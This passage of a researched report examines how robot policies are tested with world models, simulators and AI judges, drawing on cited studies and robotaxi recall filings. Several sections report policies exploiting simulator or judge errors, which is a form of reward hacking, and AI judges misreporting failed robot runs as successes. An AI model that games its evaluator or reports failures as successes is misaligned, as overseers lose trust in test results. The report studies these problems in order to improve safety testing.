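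The type of test probably matters too. In a closed-loop test, unlike an open-loop one, small errors in the images can compound through the policy's responses. If these errors had a 3% chance of making the policy fail in each second, they would ruin about 22% of otherwise successful runs in an 8-second test like the Veo study's, and about 55% in a 26-second LIBERO task. Compounding can't be the whole explanation, because DreamDojo's robot failed at the first step of its task, picking up the soup. The more likely cause of that failure is that the model generates the moment of contact badly.

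A closed-loop test can also make results more optimistic. If a mug slips in the real gripper, a good policy detects the slip and grips again. If the world model leaves the slip out of the video, the policy continues as normal and the run succeeds, so the test doesn't show whether the robot can recover from a slip.

Cutting runs short would also make a world model's success rates too low, but Zhang and colleagues largely ruled this out for RoboTwin. They extended 3,500 generated runs that had reached the time limit without success, and only 17 went on to succeed.

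Developers can roughly check for both errors without new real trials. They could replay the commands from 50 recorded successes in the world model, then replay them with the gripper held open, which could never lift a real mug. If the generated mug reached the rack in 40 of the first 50 replays and 15 of the second 50, u would be about 20% and m about 30%. A gripper that never closes is an obvious fault, so m would probably be higher for subtler ones. Because the commands are fixed, this check also can't reveal errors that arise when the policy reacts to what it sees.

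### Comparing generated runs with real ones

*GigaWorld-1* presents WMBench, a larger closed-loop comparison against real robots. It covers eight tasks and 2,989 recordings, about half from people operating the robot remotely and half from policies that sometimes failed. The test set is balanced between successes and failures, so a world model that always showed success would often be wrong.

More than 100 teams entered world models in a public competition based on the benchmark. The researchers sampled 324,000 short generated clips, which made up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs, and three people scored each run:

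| Score | Outcome matches the real run | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score. Part of that correlation is built into the scale, because the difference between a 3 and a 2, or between a 1 and a 0, depends only on the quality of the video. Some very poor entries in the competition probably raised the correlation further. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that realistic video is a poor guide to whether a model preserves failures. Some visual measures were misleading. The steadiness of the background, for example, had a correlation of -0.45 with the score, partly because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly steady.

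The researchers also trained an AI judge to replace the human scorers. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 88% of the time and came within one level 99% of the time. But scores of 1 and 2 are only one level apart, and they disagree about whether the generated outcome was correct. The scale also doesn't distinguish missed failures from spurious ones, so a high average score doesn't reveal the miss rate.

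If Yang and colleagues' explanation is right, making generated robots follow their commands more closely should reduce optimism bias, and *GigaWorld-1* offers evidence on how to do this. The researchers scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path, with higher scores being better. A model that received no commands scored 0.158. Supplying the commands through the model's attention layers, which weigh different pieces of information against each other, raised the score only to 0.162. It reached 0.353 when the researchers drew the gripper's commanded position as an image, lined up with the camera's view, and supplied it alongside the video. They also gave the model a memory of the first frame and recent frames, which kept 40-second videos closer to the real recordings.

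The finished model, which combines these changes with more than 12,000 hours of training video, beat strong competitors by 14.9% on the benchmark's main measure of how well a world model evaluates policies. However, generating the arm's path more accurately doesn't guarantee that a model will predict failures better. The generated hand can follow its commands exactly and still hold a mug that should have fallen. Yang and colleagues recommend training on more failures, and on pairs of videos in which the same scene ends differently because the robot acted differently.

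## What happens when synthetic data trains both the robot and its tests?

Developers also use simulators and world models to train robots. The dish robot's policy might practise on thousands of runs generated by a world model while another AI model scores each one. Its developers might then test the improved policy in the same world model before putting the robot in a kitchen. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, warn that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for training them if they can exploit the simulator's errors.

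### Blind spots and exploitation

An error in the world model can hide a weakness that the policy already has. If the generated videos never show a wet mug slipping, the policy gets no practice with wet mugs and the test includes no slips. The robot drops as many wet mugs as before, but its test score rises as it improves at other tasks, so the developers have less reason to look for the problem.

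Training can also create a new weakness by rewarding whatever the world model gets wrong. Suppose the dish robot can grip a mug in two ways:

| Grip | Success in the world model | Success in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 90% | 95% |
| Loose | 95% | 40% |

The original policy grips firmly, so the world model's prediction of its success rate is off by only 5 points. Training in the world model then favours the loose grip. Predicted success rises to 95% while real success falls to 40%, so the error grows to 55 points even though the world model hasn't changed. Comparing the world model with real trials before training would not have revealed this error. Rerunning the test wouldn't expose it either because, unlike simulation optimisation bias, it doesn't come from luck.

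### Practice in generated video

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, built a world model called Prophet for this kind of practice. It starts from a camera image, generates 20 frames from 20 planned movements, and gives the policy the last frame so that it can plan again. For the real-robot tasks, an AI judge that reads images and text then looks at 20 frames from the whole run and votes five times on whether the robot succeeded. If R is 1 for a run the judge calls a success and 0 for a failure, run i gets the score

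$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation within a group of runs. (A small constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.) Training makes the movements in high-scoring runs more likely. If two runs out of eight succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about -0.6. If all eight succeed, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing, so this kind of training needs a world model that can show failure.

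Prophet generated failures, such as missed grasps and arms that stopped short of an object, even after its final training on recordings that contained only successes. The evidence is a selection of examples, so it doesn't show how often Prophet generates a failure when a real robot would fail.

The researchers gave three policies 100 rounds of practice on each of four tasks, which included putting a bottle in a box and pulling a tissue out of its packet. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 240 trials behind each of these figures:

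| Policy | Real success before practice | Real success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| π0.5 | 52.1% | 82.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 35.4% | 62.9% |

These gains are too large to be luck, and the real arm doesn't share Prophet's errors. In one task, π0.5 learned to grasp a bowl from the right, although every recorded demonstration showed a grasp from the left. Its success rate on the real arm rose from 52% to 83%. A policy that exploited a flaw in Prophet could also have produced an unfamiliar movement and scored well on video, so the developers needed the real trials to tell whether the new grasp worked.

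Prophet had at least one error that a policy could exploit. People sometimes adjusted an object's position while recording demonstrations, and Prophet learned to move objects in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign that Prophet reproduces its data faithfully, but a policy could learn to depend on these adjustments, and nobody will adjust the tissue box in an ordinary kitchen. The error apparently did little harm here, since π0.5's real-world success rate with tissues rose from 33% to 67%.

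The researchers did not compare the improved policies' success inside Prophet with their real results, so we don't know whether Prophet's predictions became less accurate as the policies changed. The real trials also compared each policy only with its earlier version, so they don't show whether putting the same effort into more real demonstrations would have helped as much.

### Giving doubtful runs less weight

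Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to limit exploitation by estimating how far each generated clip can be trusted. They replayed recorded commands in a world model and compared each eight-frame clip with the real recording. The comparison covered the scene's appearance, depth and motion, and they also scored the clip's image quality. Together these measures gave each clip an error score between 0 and 1. During practice there is no real recording to compare with, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the score from the clip, the commands and two earlier images. The reward for each clip then becomes

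$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where R is the original reward, H is the predicted error and α sets the size of the penalty. If α is 0.3 and H is 0.5, a success counts as 0.85 instead of 1. A failure has a reward of 0 whatever the value of H, so the method can't correct a run in which the world model wrongly shows the mug falling.

The researchers checked the predictions on 50 clips, 18 of which people had marked as containing false content. Given one clip from each group, the model gave the false one the higher error score about 94% of the time. Ranking the clips by image quality alone worked only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, because the false clips tended to look better.

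The effect on the robot is less clear. On LIBERO, the full HaWMPO method raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, but the same training without error scores reached 60.9%. Most of that 2.8-point difference came from one of the three groups of tasks. On another group, the error scores lowered success by 2.4 points, though a stronger penalty did better there. A real G1 humanoid, putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand, succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with HaWMPO, 29 with WoVR, the method it extends, and 27 with the original policy. With so few trials, even the gain over the original policy could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

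The world model and the model that predicts its errors were both trained on recorded commands, and both stay fixed while the policy changes. If the policy learns an unusual movement, the world model might mispredict the result and the second model might miss the error. The researchers tested the finished policies in LIBERO and on the humanoid, but not in the world model used to train them, so their results don't show how often this happens.

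### Failures made to order

A failure detector is an AI model that uses images of a robot's attempt to classify the attempt as a success or a failure. Developers use these detectors to score tests and to trigger another attempt when a robot fails. When they use a detector's output as a reward in training, they call it a reward model. Most robot recordings show successes, so developers often create examples of failure by altering successful demonstrations.

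In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built more than 36,000 examples of successes and failures this way. In the simulator RLBench, they changed the robot's movements so that it left its gripper open, missed the object, took the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. They couldn't change the movements in real recordings, so they changed the written instruction or replaced the last image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. A detector can learn from these real images that the robot moved the wrong dish, but not what a mug looks like when it slips from a real gripper.

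The choice of disturbances therefore determines which failures a detector learns to catch. Suppose half of the dish robot's real failures are slips, and the synthetic set contains none. A detector that catches 90% of the kinds of failure it trained on and 30% of slips would catch 90% of failures in a synthetic test but only 60% in the kitchen. Pacaud and colleagues compared their mix of synthetic failures with the mix a policy produced on 92 tasks and found the two similar. But the policy also ran in RLBench, so the comparison can't reveal failures that RLBench leaves out.

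They also measured how training on each kind of failure changed the accuracy of their detector, Guardian. The last three columns show its accuracy on real-world datasets that it hadn't trained on.

| Training failures | RLBench (synthetic) | Real images (synthetic) | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 69% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| RLBench only | 82% | 70% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
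| Real images only | 65% | 86% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 88% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on RLBench alone raised accuracy by 17 points on simulated failures but lowered it by 9 on RoboVQA. Training on both kinds of synthetic failure raised accuracy on every set, which is good evidence that varied synthetic failures can help a detector generalize. However, some of the real-world sets contain artificial failures. People staged those in RoboFail, and about half of those in UR5-Fail are faulty plans that the researchers made with their own method.

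*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) ran a broader test, with 13 detectors and 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector gets right. Guessing scores 0.5. The table compares scores on two synthetic sets with the average over six sets of failures that occurred naturally on real robots. RoboReward is a reward model, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 are general-purpose models with no robot training.

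| Detector | Guardian's synthetic set | RoboReward's synthetic set | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| RoboReward | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Guardian and RoboReward each did best on the synthetic set from their own developers. Guardian scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on five of the six natural sets and 0.74 on the sixth, UR5-Fail, which also comes from its developers. Gemma 4 did equally well on the natural sets and on Guardian's synthetic set, so Guardian's drop probably comes from its training rather than from natural failures being harder. All five specialised detectors in the study scored below the general models they were built from, some slightly and others clearly.

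A detector can also learn to recognise the disturbance that causes a failure instead of the failure itself. Zhang and colleagues edited successful commands, used Prophet to generate videos of the resulting failures, and trained a judge on them. They dropped the idea because the judge learned to recognise the style of those videos. It would probably have seemed excellent if they had tested it on more videos made the same way.

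### Judges that lean towards success

The best detector in FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four when successes and failures are weighted equally. Detectors did well when they only had to identify which object had moved. On a set of assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, none scored above 0.60.

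A model's high agreement with people on one set of videos can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another. Navasardyan and colleagues note that GPT-4o scored 0.89 on one set of robot videos before it was used to judge runs generated by WorldGym, another world model. In FailBench it averaged 0.69. A detector's accuracy also depends on the mix of successes and failures in the test. RoboFAC, a specialised detector, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. In FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, it identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

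More often, judges seem to count uncertain outcomes as successes. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma 4's written reasoning and found that it often mentioned an uncertainty but still concluded that the robot had succeeded. In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma 4's output described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. This was an informal reading of a small share of one model's errors, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. Cropping the video to the part that settles the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points.

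This habit could coincide with a world model's optimism bias. Let m be the share of real failures that the world model shows as successes, c the share of those that the judge rejects anyway (perhaps because the mug floats), and j the share of visible failures that the judge accepts. The miss rate is then

$$\text{miss rate} = m(1-c) + (1-m)\,j.$$

If m is 30%, j is 20% and the judge catches half of the false successes, the miss rate is 29%. If the judge catches none, because it also counts an unclear grip as a success, the miss rate is 44%. Adding more votes from the same judge would not help with an error it makes every time. FailBench contains no generated video, so we can't use it to determine which case is closer to the truth.

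Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two errors by running the same commands in LIBERO and Prophet, then training a judge to predict LIBERO's outcome from Prophet's video. Such a judge can learn which convincing videos tend to go with failures. They found its rewards good enough for training, but still noisy.

### Good practice can be a bad test

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in LIBERO using only a judge's verdicts as rewards, while the simulator recorded the true outcomes. The true success rate rose from about 55% to 70% over roughly the first 300 updates, then stalled and fell, while the success rate based on the judge's verdicts stayed high. The judge labelled about 8% of failures as successes at the start and 30% later on, so the policy had apparently moved towards the kinds of failure that the judge mislabelled.

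A shorter run stopped after 200 updates. True success rose throughout, even though the judge was accepting about 35% of failures by the end. A stricter judge accepted 10% to 20% of failures but rejected 20% to 30% of real successes, and the policy trained with it didn't improve. Recognising successes seems to matter more for training than catching failures does. But a safety test has to catch failures, and a judge that accepts 35% of them would give the test a miss rate of at least 35%, even if the videos were perfect.

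Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to monitor a real robot arm and make it retry up to three times after a failure. Successes rose from 34 to 44 in 60 ordinary trials, and from 9 to 38 in 60 trials in which a person moved or swapped the objects. Those disturbances resemble the wrong objects and wrong positions in Guardian's training data, which may explain why it helped so much here and so little on other laboratories' recordings. If Guardian misses a failure during a task, the robot performs no worse than it would without a detector, but if it misses one in a test, the developers record the failure as a pass.

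Training in one world model and testing in another may not remove shared errors, because both may be built from related models. HaWMPO's world model is adapted from Wan 2.2, and Prophet compresses its video with a component from Wan 2.1. Using new scenes doesn't remove a shared error either. Jain and colleagues kept the training scenes separate from the test scenes when they gave policies extra training for their simulator, but any error in the simulator's contact physics would have affected both.

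## How can a small number of real trials correct a simulator?

If a policy's training and its tests share an error, more simulation won't reveal it, so developers have to run the real robot. Suppose the dish robot's developers have 10,000 simulated runs and time for 100 real ones. They can use the real runs to look for failures the simulator missed, or to estimate how far the simulated success rate is from the real one. The two aims require different test conditions.

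### Which conditions to retest

Retesting simulated failures on the real robot shows which of them need a repair. To find failures the simulator missed, developers can start by retesting the passes in which the simulated robot almost failed. If a simulated mug cleared the rack by 3 millimetres and the simulator's positions are typically off by 5 millimetres, the real mug could easily hit the rack. Developers should also retest a random sample of the other passes, which they need to estimate how often the simulator misses a failure.

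Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to choose tests for a real self-driving car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stood still. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead at that distance would be 0.4 metres from the bumper. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe.

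The researchers picked seven tests for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. They included tests that had passed in simulation but were close to ones that failed, because a small timing error on the track could make a passing test unsafe.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
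| Safe, and similar only to safe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and then hit it. Of the runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, 62.5% were, and 93.3% of the others were safe. If the simulator's predictions were no better than chance, five or more of the six unsafe runs would be among those it predicted to be unsafe less than 1% of the time. Simulation also saved a lot of searching, since seven tests picked at random would probably have included none of the simulated failures.

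The simulator still missed a serious problem. In one test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but in one of three track runs the real car came within 1.94 metres. That left at most about a metre between the side of the car and the middle of the dummy. The simulated distance was the second largest of the seven tests, so developers who looked only for small distances would have skipped this test. The researchers included it because similar tests had failed.

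Results also varied between runs of the same test. In five runs of one test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Both tests that failed in simulation had safe and unsafe runs on the track, so a single safe run wouldn't have shown that a simulated failure was spurious. Some of the variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. But when Fremont and colleagues put the timings recorded on the track into the simulator, the simulated car's path still differed from the real one by much more than repeated simulations differed from each other. They concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

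The track runs also helped to explain the failures. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo apparently kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it had failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. These problems need different fixes, and the developers couldn't have worked out which to make from the simulated distances alone.

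### Why clear passes matter

None of the seven track tests was chosen at random from the simulated passes, so the study can't provide a miss rate for the whole scene.

Suppose the dish robot's developers divide their 100 real trials as follows:

| Result in simulation | Simulated runs | Real trials | Real failures | Estimated real failures in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1,000 | 30 | 25 | 830 |
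| Near miss | 500 | 30 | 18 | 300 |
| Clear pass | 8,500 | 40 | 5 | 1,060 |

The last column applies the failure rate in the real trials to all the simulated runs in that row. By this estimate, the robot would fail in about 22% of conditions in reality, and the simulator would miss about 62% of those failures. Near misses failed in 60% of real trials and clear passes in only 12.5%, but clear passes account for more than three times as many missed failures because there are far more of them. Developers who retested only failures and near misses would find many problems to repair but overlook most of the failures the simulator missed. The estimate is rough because the rate for clear passes rests on five failures in 40 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 27%.

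### Letting early trials guide later ones

*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* describes a method that tests the real robot only in conditions where it succeeded in simulation. The researchers first simulate hundreds of conditions with different amounts of noise and set aside those in which the robot fails. They then run the real robot in a spread of the remaining conditions. They use these results and the simulated failures to train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result in an untested condition from the results in similar ones. For each later run, they choose a condition that the model predicts is safe and that is far from those already tested, then retrain the model with the result.

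The researchers corrected the model with 20 real runs of an arm that pushes a T-shaped block and 30 of a small racing car, then checked its predictions against 20 new real runs of each robot. The reported percentages imply that the arm failed in nine of its 20 new runs. A model trained only on simulation predicted one of those failures, and the corrected model predicted eight. The corrected model also wrongly predicted failure in two of the arm's 11 successful runs, up from one. For the car, the correction raised the number of failures predicted from four of 11 to all 11.

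These improvements are large partly because the simulators left out something important. In the block-pushing simulation, the tool had no robot arm attached, so it could reach places that the real arm couldn't. The simulated car didn't skid at high speed. Each experiment also varied only two things, such as the car's speed and the width of its path. Twenty or thirty runs can cover the combinations of two variables fairly well, but they would leave most combinations untested if the developers also varied lighting, friction and the shape of each mug.

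*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* uses similar models, but no simulator, to estimate how well a robot performs across all conditions. The researchers varied an object's position, the table height and the camera's viewpoint. After 30 random trials, their method chooses the condition that should be most informative. In the simplest version, this is the one where the model is least certain. To compare the method with random testing, they tested all 2,331 valid combinations on a real arm, at about a minute each, and replayed the selection process using the recorded results. With a limit of 100 trials, the method typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

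That saving is useful, but it depends on a policy doing much the same thing each time a condition is repeated. The researchers' robot did, but Fremont and colleagues' car behaved very differently from one run to the next. Trials chosen this way are also not a random sample, so their average could be well above or below the robot's true success rate.

### Correcting the simulated success rate

To correct a success rate, Badithela and colleagues developed a method called SureSim. Developers draw a large set of conditions at random and simulate all of them. They then choose a few of these at random and run the real robot in each. Let f(Xᵢ) be the simulated score in condition i and Yᵢ the real score. With n paired trials and N conditions tested only in simulation, the corrected estimate is

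$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f(X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

The estimate adds the
average simulated score to the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. If simulated scores are ten points too high, the second part subtracts ten points on average. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the simulator is poor, though a poor simulator makes it less precise. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They have also used it in astronomy to combine a few galaxy classifications made by people with many made by software.

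Suppose the dish robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs, and its developers choose 100 of those conditions at random for real trials:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 74 | 14 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 2 | 10 |

In these 100 conditions, the robot succeeds 88 times in simulation and 76 times in reality, so its real success rate is 12 percentage points lower. Subtracting those 12 points from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

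The standard error describes how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. The real and simulated results differ in 16 of the 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 - 0.12^2}{100}} \approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 percentage points. If the developers ignored the simulator and used only the real trials, they would estimate 76% with a standard error of 4.3 points. They would need about 125 real trials to reach 3.8 points that way, so the 10,000 simulated runs are worth about 25 real ones.

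Another million simulated runs would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026) make the same criticism of existing methods that combine simulated and real trials in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*. Their method weights each real trial according to how confidently a collection of varied simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average. In tests on a real arm, it gave a better estimate of how accurately the arm placed objects than a plain average did, even though the simulated data had no connection to the arm. But unequal weights can bias the estimate, and they prove that the method beats a plain average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds.

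The corrected success rate is an average, so it also doesn't show the missed failures, which in this example are 14 of the 24 real failures, or 58%.

### What SureSim saved on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested whether a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate could handle other objects. They also tested π0 after training it to put seven kinds of object in a box. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. Each estimate used 60 pairs, and the savings are relative to using real trials alone.

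| Policy | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | -0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, each pair used the average of five real runs with one object, so 60 pairs took 300 runs. A developer who could do only 60 real runs would get a much less precise estimate.

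SureSim saves trials only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If the two sets of scores have the same variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5. This correlation is across conditions for one policy, whereas the studies discussed earlier measured correlation across policies. A simulator that ranks policies well may therefore be of little use for this correction. Badithela and colleagues improved the match between real and simulated scores by using the same random seeds in both settings and by averaging simulated runs from slightly different starting positions.

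In the last row of the table, π0 had an average real score of 0.98, so the simulator had almost no variation to predict. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because a robot nearly ready for release should also succeed almost every time.

Another problem was that the extra simulated runs used different objects, drawn from a library of more than 2,000, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 for copies of the real objects and 0.77 for the library objects. Applying the correction to these averages gives about 0.78, but π0 scored about 0.83 in real trials with the original objects. The library objects may have been harder to handle. The correction removes the simulator's bias only if the paired conditions and the extra ones come from the same mix. For the dish robot, the developers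 would need to simulate the kinds of dishes that families own.

Other researchers have begun to use the method. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which presents a framework for testing delicate manipulation, applies the same correction to simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real ones.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the developers run 300 real trials and see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

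$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of the 300 trials fails, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a robot that stacks 30 loads of dishes a day would still fail about once every three days. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developers would need 3,000 trials without a failure.

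The limit holds only if the trials are independent, and it applies only to the conditions they represent. Three hundred runs with the same mug in the same place show very little about wine glasses. If the developers change the policy after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

Even the 1% limit can take days of testing to establish. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their track test, and another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take six days after the set-up and would cover only one right turn with one pedestrian.

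Paired simulation doesn't remove the need for these trials. The rule of three also applies to disagreements, so simulation and reality could still disagree in up to about 1% of conditions even if they agree in all 300 pairs and the standard error of the difference comes out as zero. Developers therefore can't use 300 matching pairs to determine whether the robot drops a knife once in 10,000 loads.

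### Sharing the real trials

Laboratories can share the work of real trials by testing each other's policies. Atreya and colleagues introduced RoboArena in 2025. Badithela and colleagues describe it as a network of evaluators in different places who compare policies two at a time on a common robot platform called DROID. They also cite AutoEval, which resets the scene and scores each run automatically.

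Shared testing could expose a policy to more rooms and objects than one laboratory has. But comparing policies in pairs only ranks them, and Badithela and colleagues still consider it difficult to run enough real trials, in enough different conditions, to support firm statistical claims. Shared trials would be more useful for correcting simulators if the evaluators recorded each starting scene in enough detail to rebuild it in simulation. Developers could then match their simulated runs with other laboratories' real runs of the same scenes.

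## What have robotaxi recalls shown, and what do regulators ask of simulators?

Robotaxi companies have far more real-world experience than any robotics laboratory, and US law requires them to report safety defects publicly. In 2026, Waymo and its Amazon-owned rival Zoox issued recalls after their cars mishandled floods, roadworks and smoke. The filings show that familiar hazards still caused failures, in Waymo's case after billions of miles of simulated driving, but they don't show what either company had simulated.

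### Waymo's World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, rearranging the road, traffic signals and other road users, or sending the car along a different route from the one recorded. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

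The examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo published no benchmark results with them and no comparison between generated and real scenes. The flooded street is therefore evidence that Waymo can generate such a scene, but not that its cars would behave the same way in a real flood. Lidar readings of water are also hard to generate, because a smooth surface can reflect the laser beam away from the sensor and leave a gap in the data.

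Waymo said its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver, and billions in simulation. The simulated total is a poor guide to how well the company had tested any one hazard. Suppose a car encounters a flooded high-speed road once in 10 million miles of ordinary driving. Two billion simulated miles with the same mix of conditions would include only about 200 such floods, while a red team could generate 10,000 of them in a small fraction of that distance.

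### Floods, roadworks and smoke

A company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo's flood recall, *26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's construction-zone recall, and *26E044* (2026) covers Zoox's smoke recall.

| Hazard | Month | Vehicles | Events described | Remedy in the filing |
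|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | May | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction zones | June | 3,871 | 13 | New software and operational changes |
| Heavy smoke | July | 105 | 1 | New software |

The flood recall followed an event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in anyway. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Waymo responded the same day with weather restrictions and changes to its maps. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA noted the lack of a final remedy and required Waymo to submit an amended report.

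Since the car had detected the water, more realistic images might not have helped much. A fairly crude simulator could have exposed the fault if the test had put deep water on a fast road and counted anything short of a full stop as a failure. Even a perfect simulator would have recorded a pass if the test had only required the car to slow down.

The construction-zone events had more than one cause. In Phoenix, six Waymos failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks, five of the cars on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A test with roadworks and no other traffic might have missed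 the second problem, because the car would have had nothing else to avoid.

Zoox issued its recall after one of its empty robotaxis drove into a fire scene on 20 June. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had marked it off with cones. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under remote guidance. Zoox reviewed its records, found no other event of this kind, and updated the software on 15 July. In the week before the recall, the top US road-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

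### Failures that came back

Waymo had installed the construction-zone software on every driverless car by 29 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. The last three happened after Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on the filings.

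California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too. The new closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles. In late November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy.

These events are rare for any one car. If all 4,488 cars had driven every day from 1 October to 9 November, there would have been about one event per 16,000 car-days. By the rule of three, a test fleet would need about 49,000 car-days, or about 16 months for 100 cars, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This estimate is rough because the true figures depend on how many cars used freeways, and because the events came in clusters, since all the cars run similar software and several may meet the same roadworks. Even so, it shows why companies can't rely on test drives alone to find faults like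 this.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another Waymo driving into a flooded street in Atlanta after the recall. In San Francisco on 18 November, by contrast, cars stopped in or near the water and blocked traffic. A simulated test that only checked whether the car stayed out of deep water could have passed a car that stopped in the middle of a junction. Developers need to test for both errors, because preventing one can easily cause the other.

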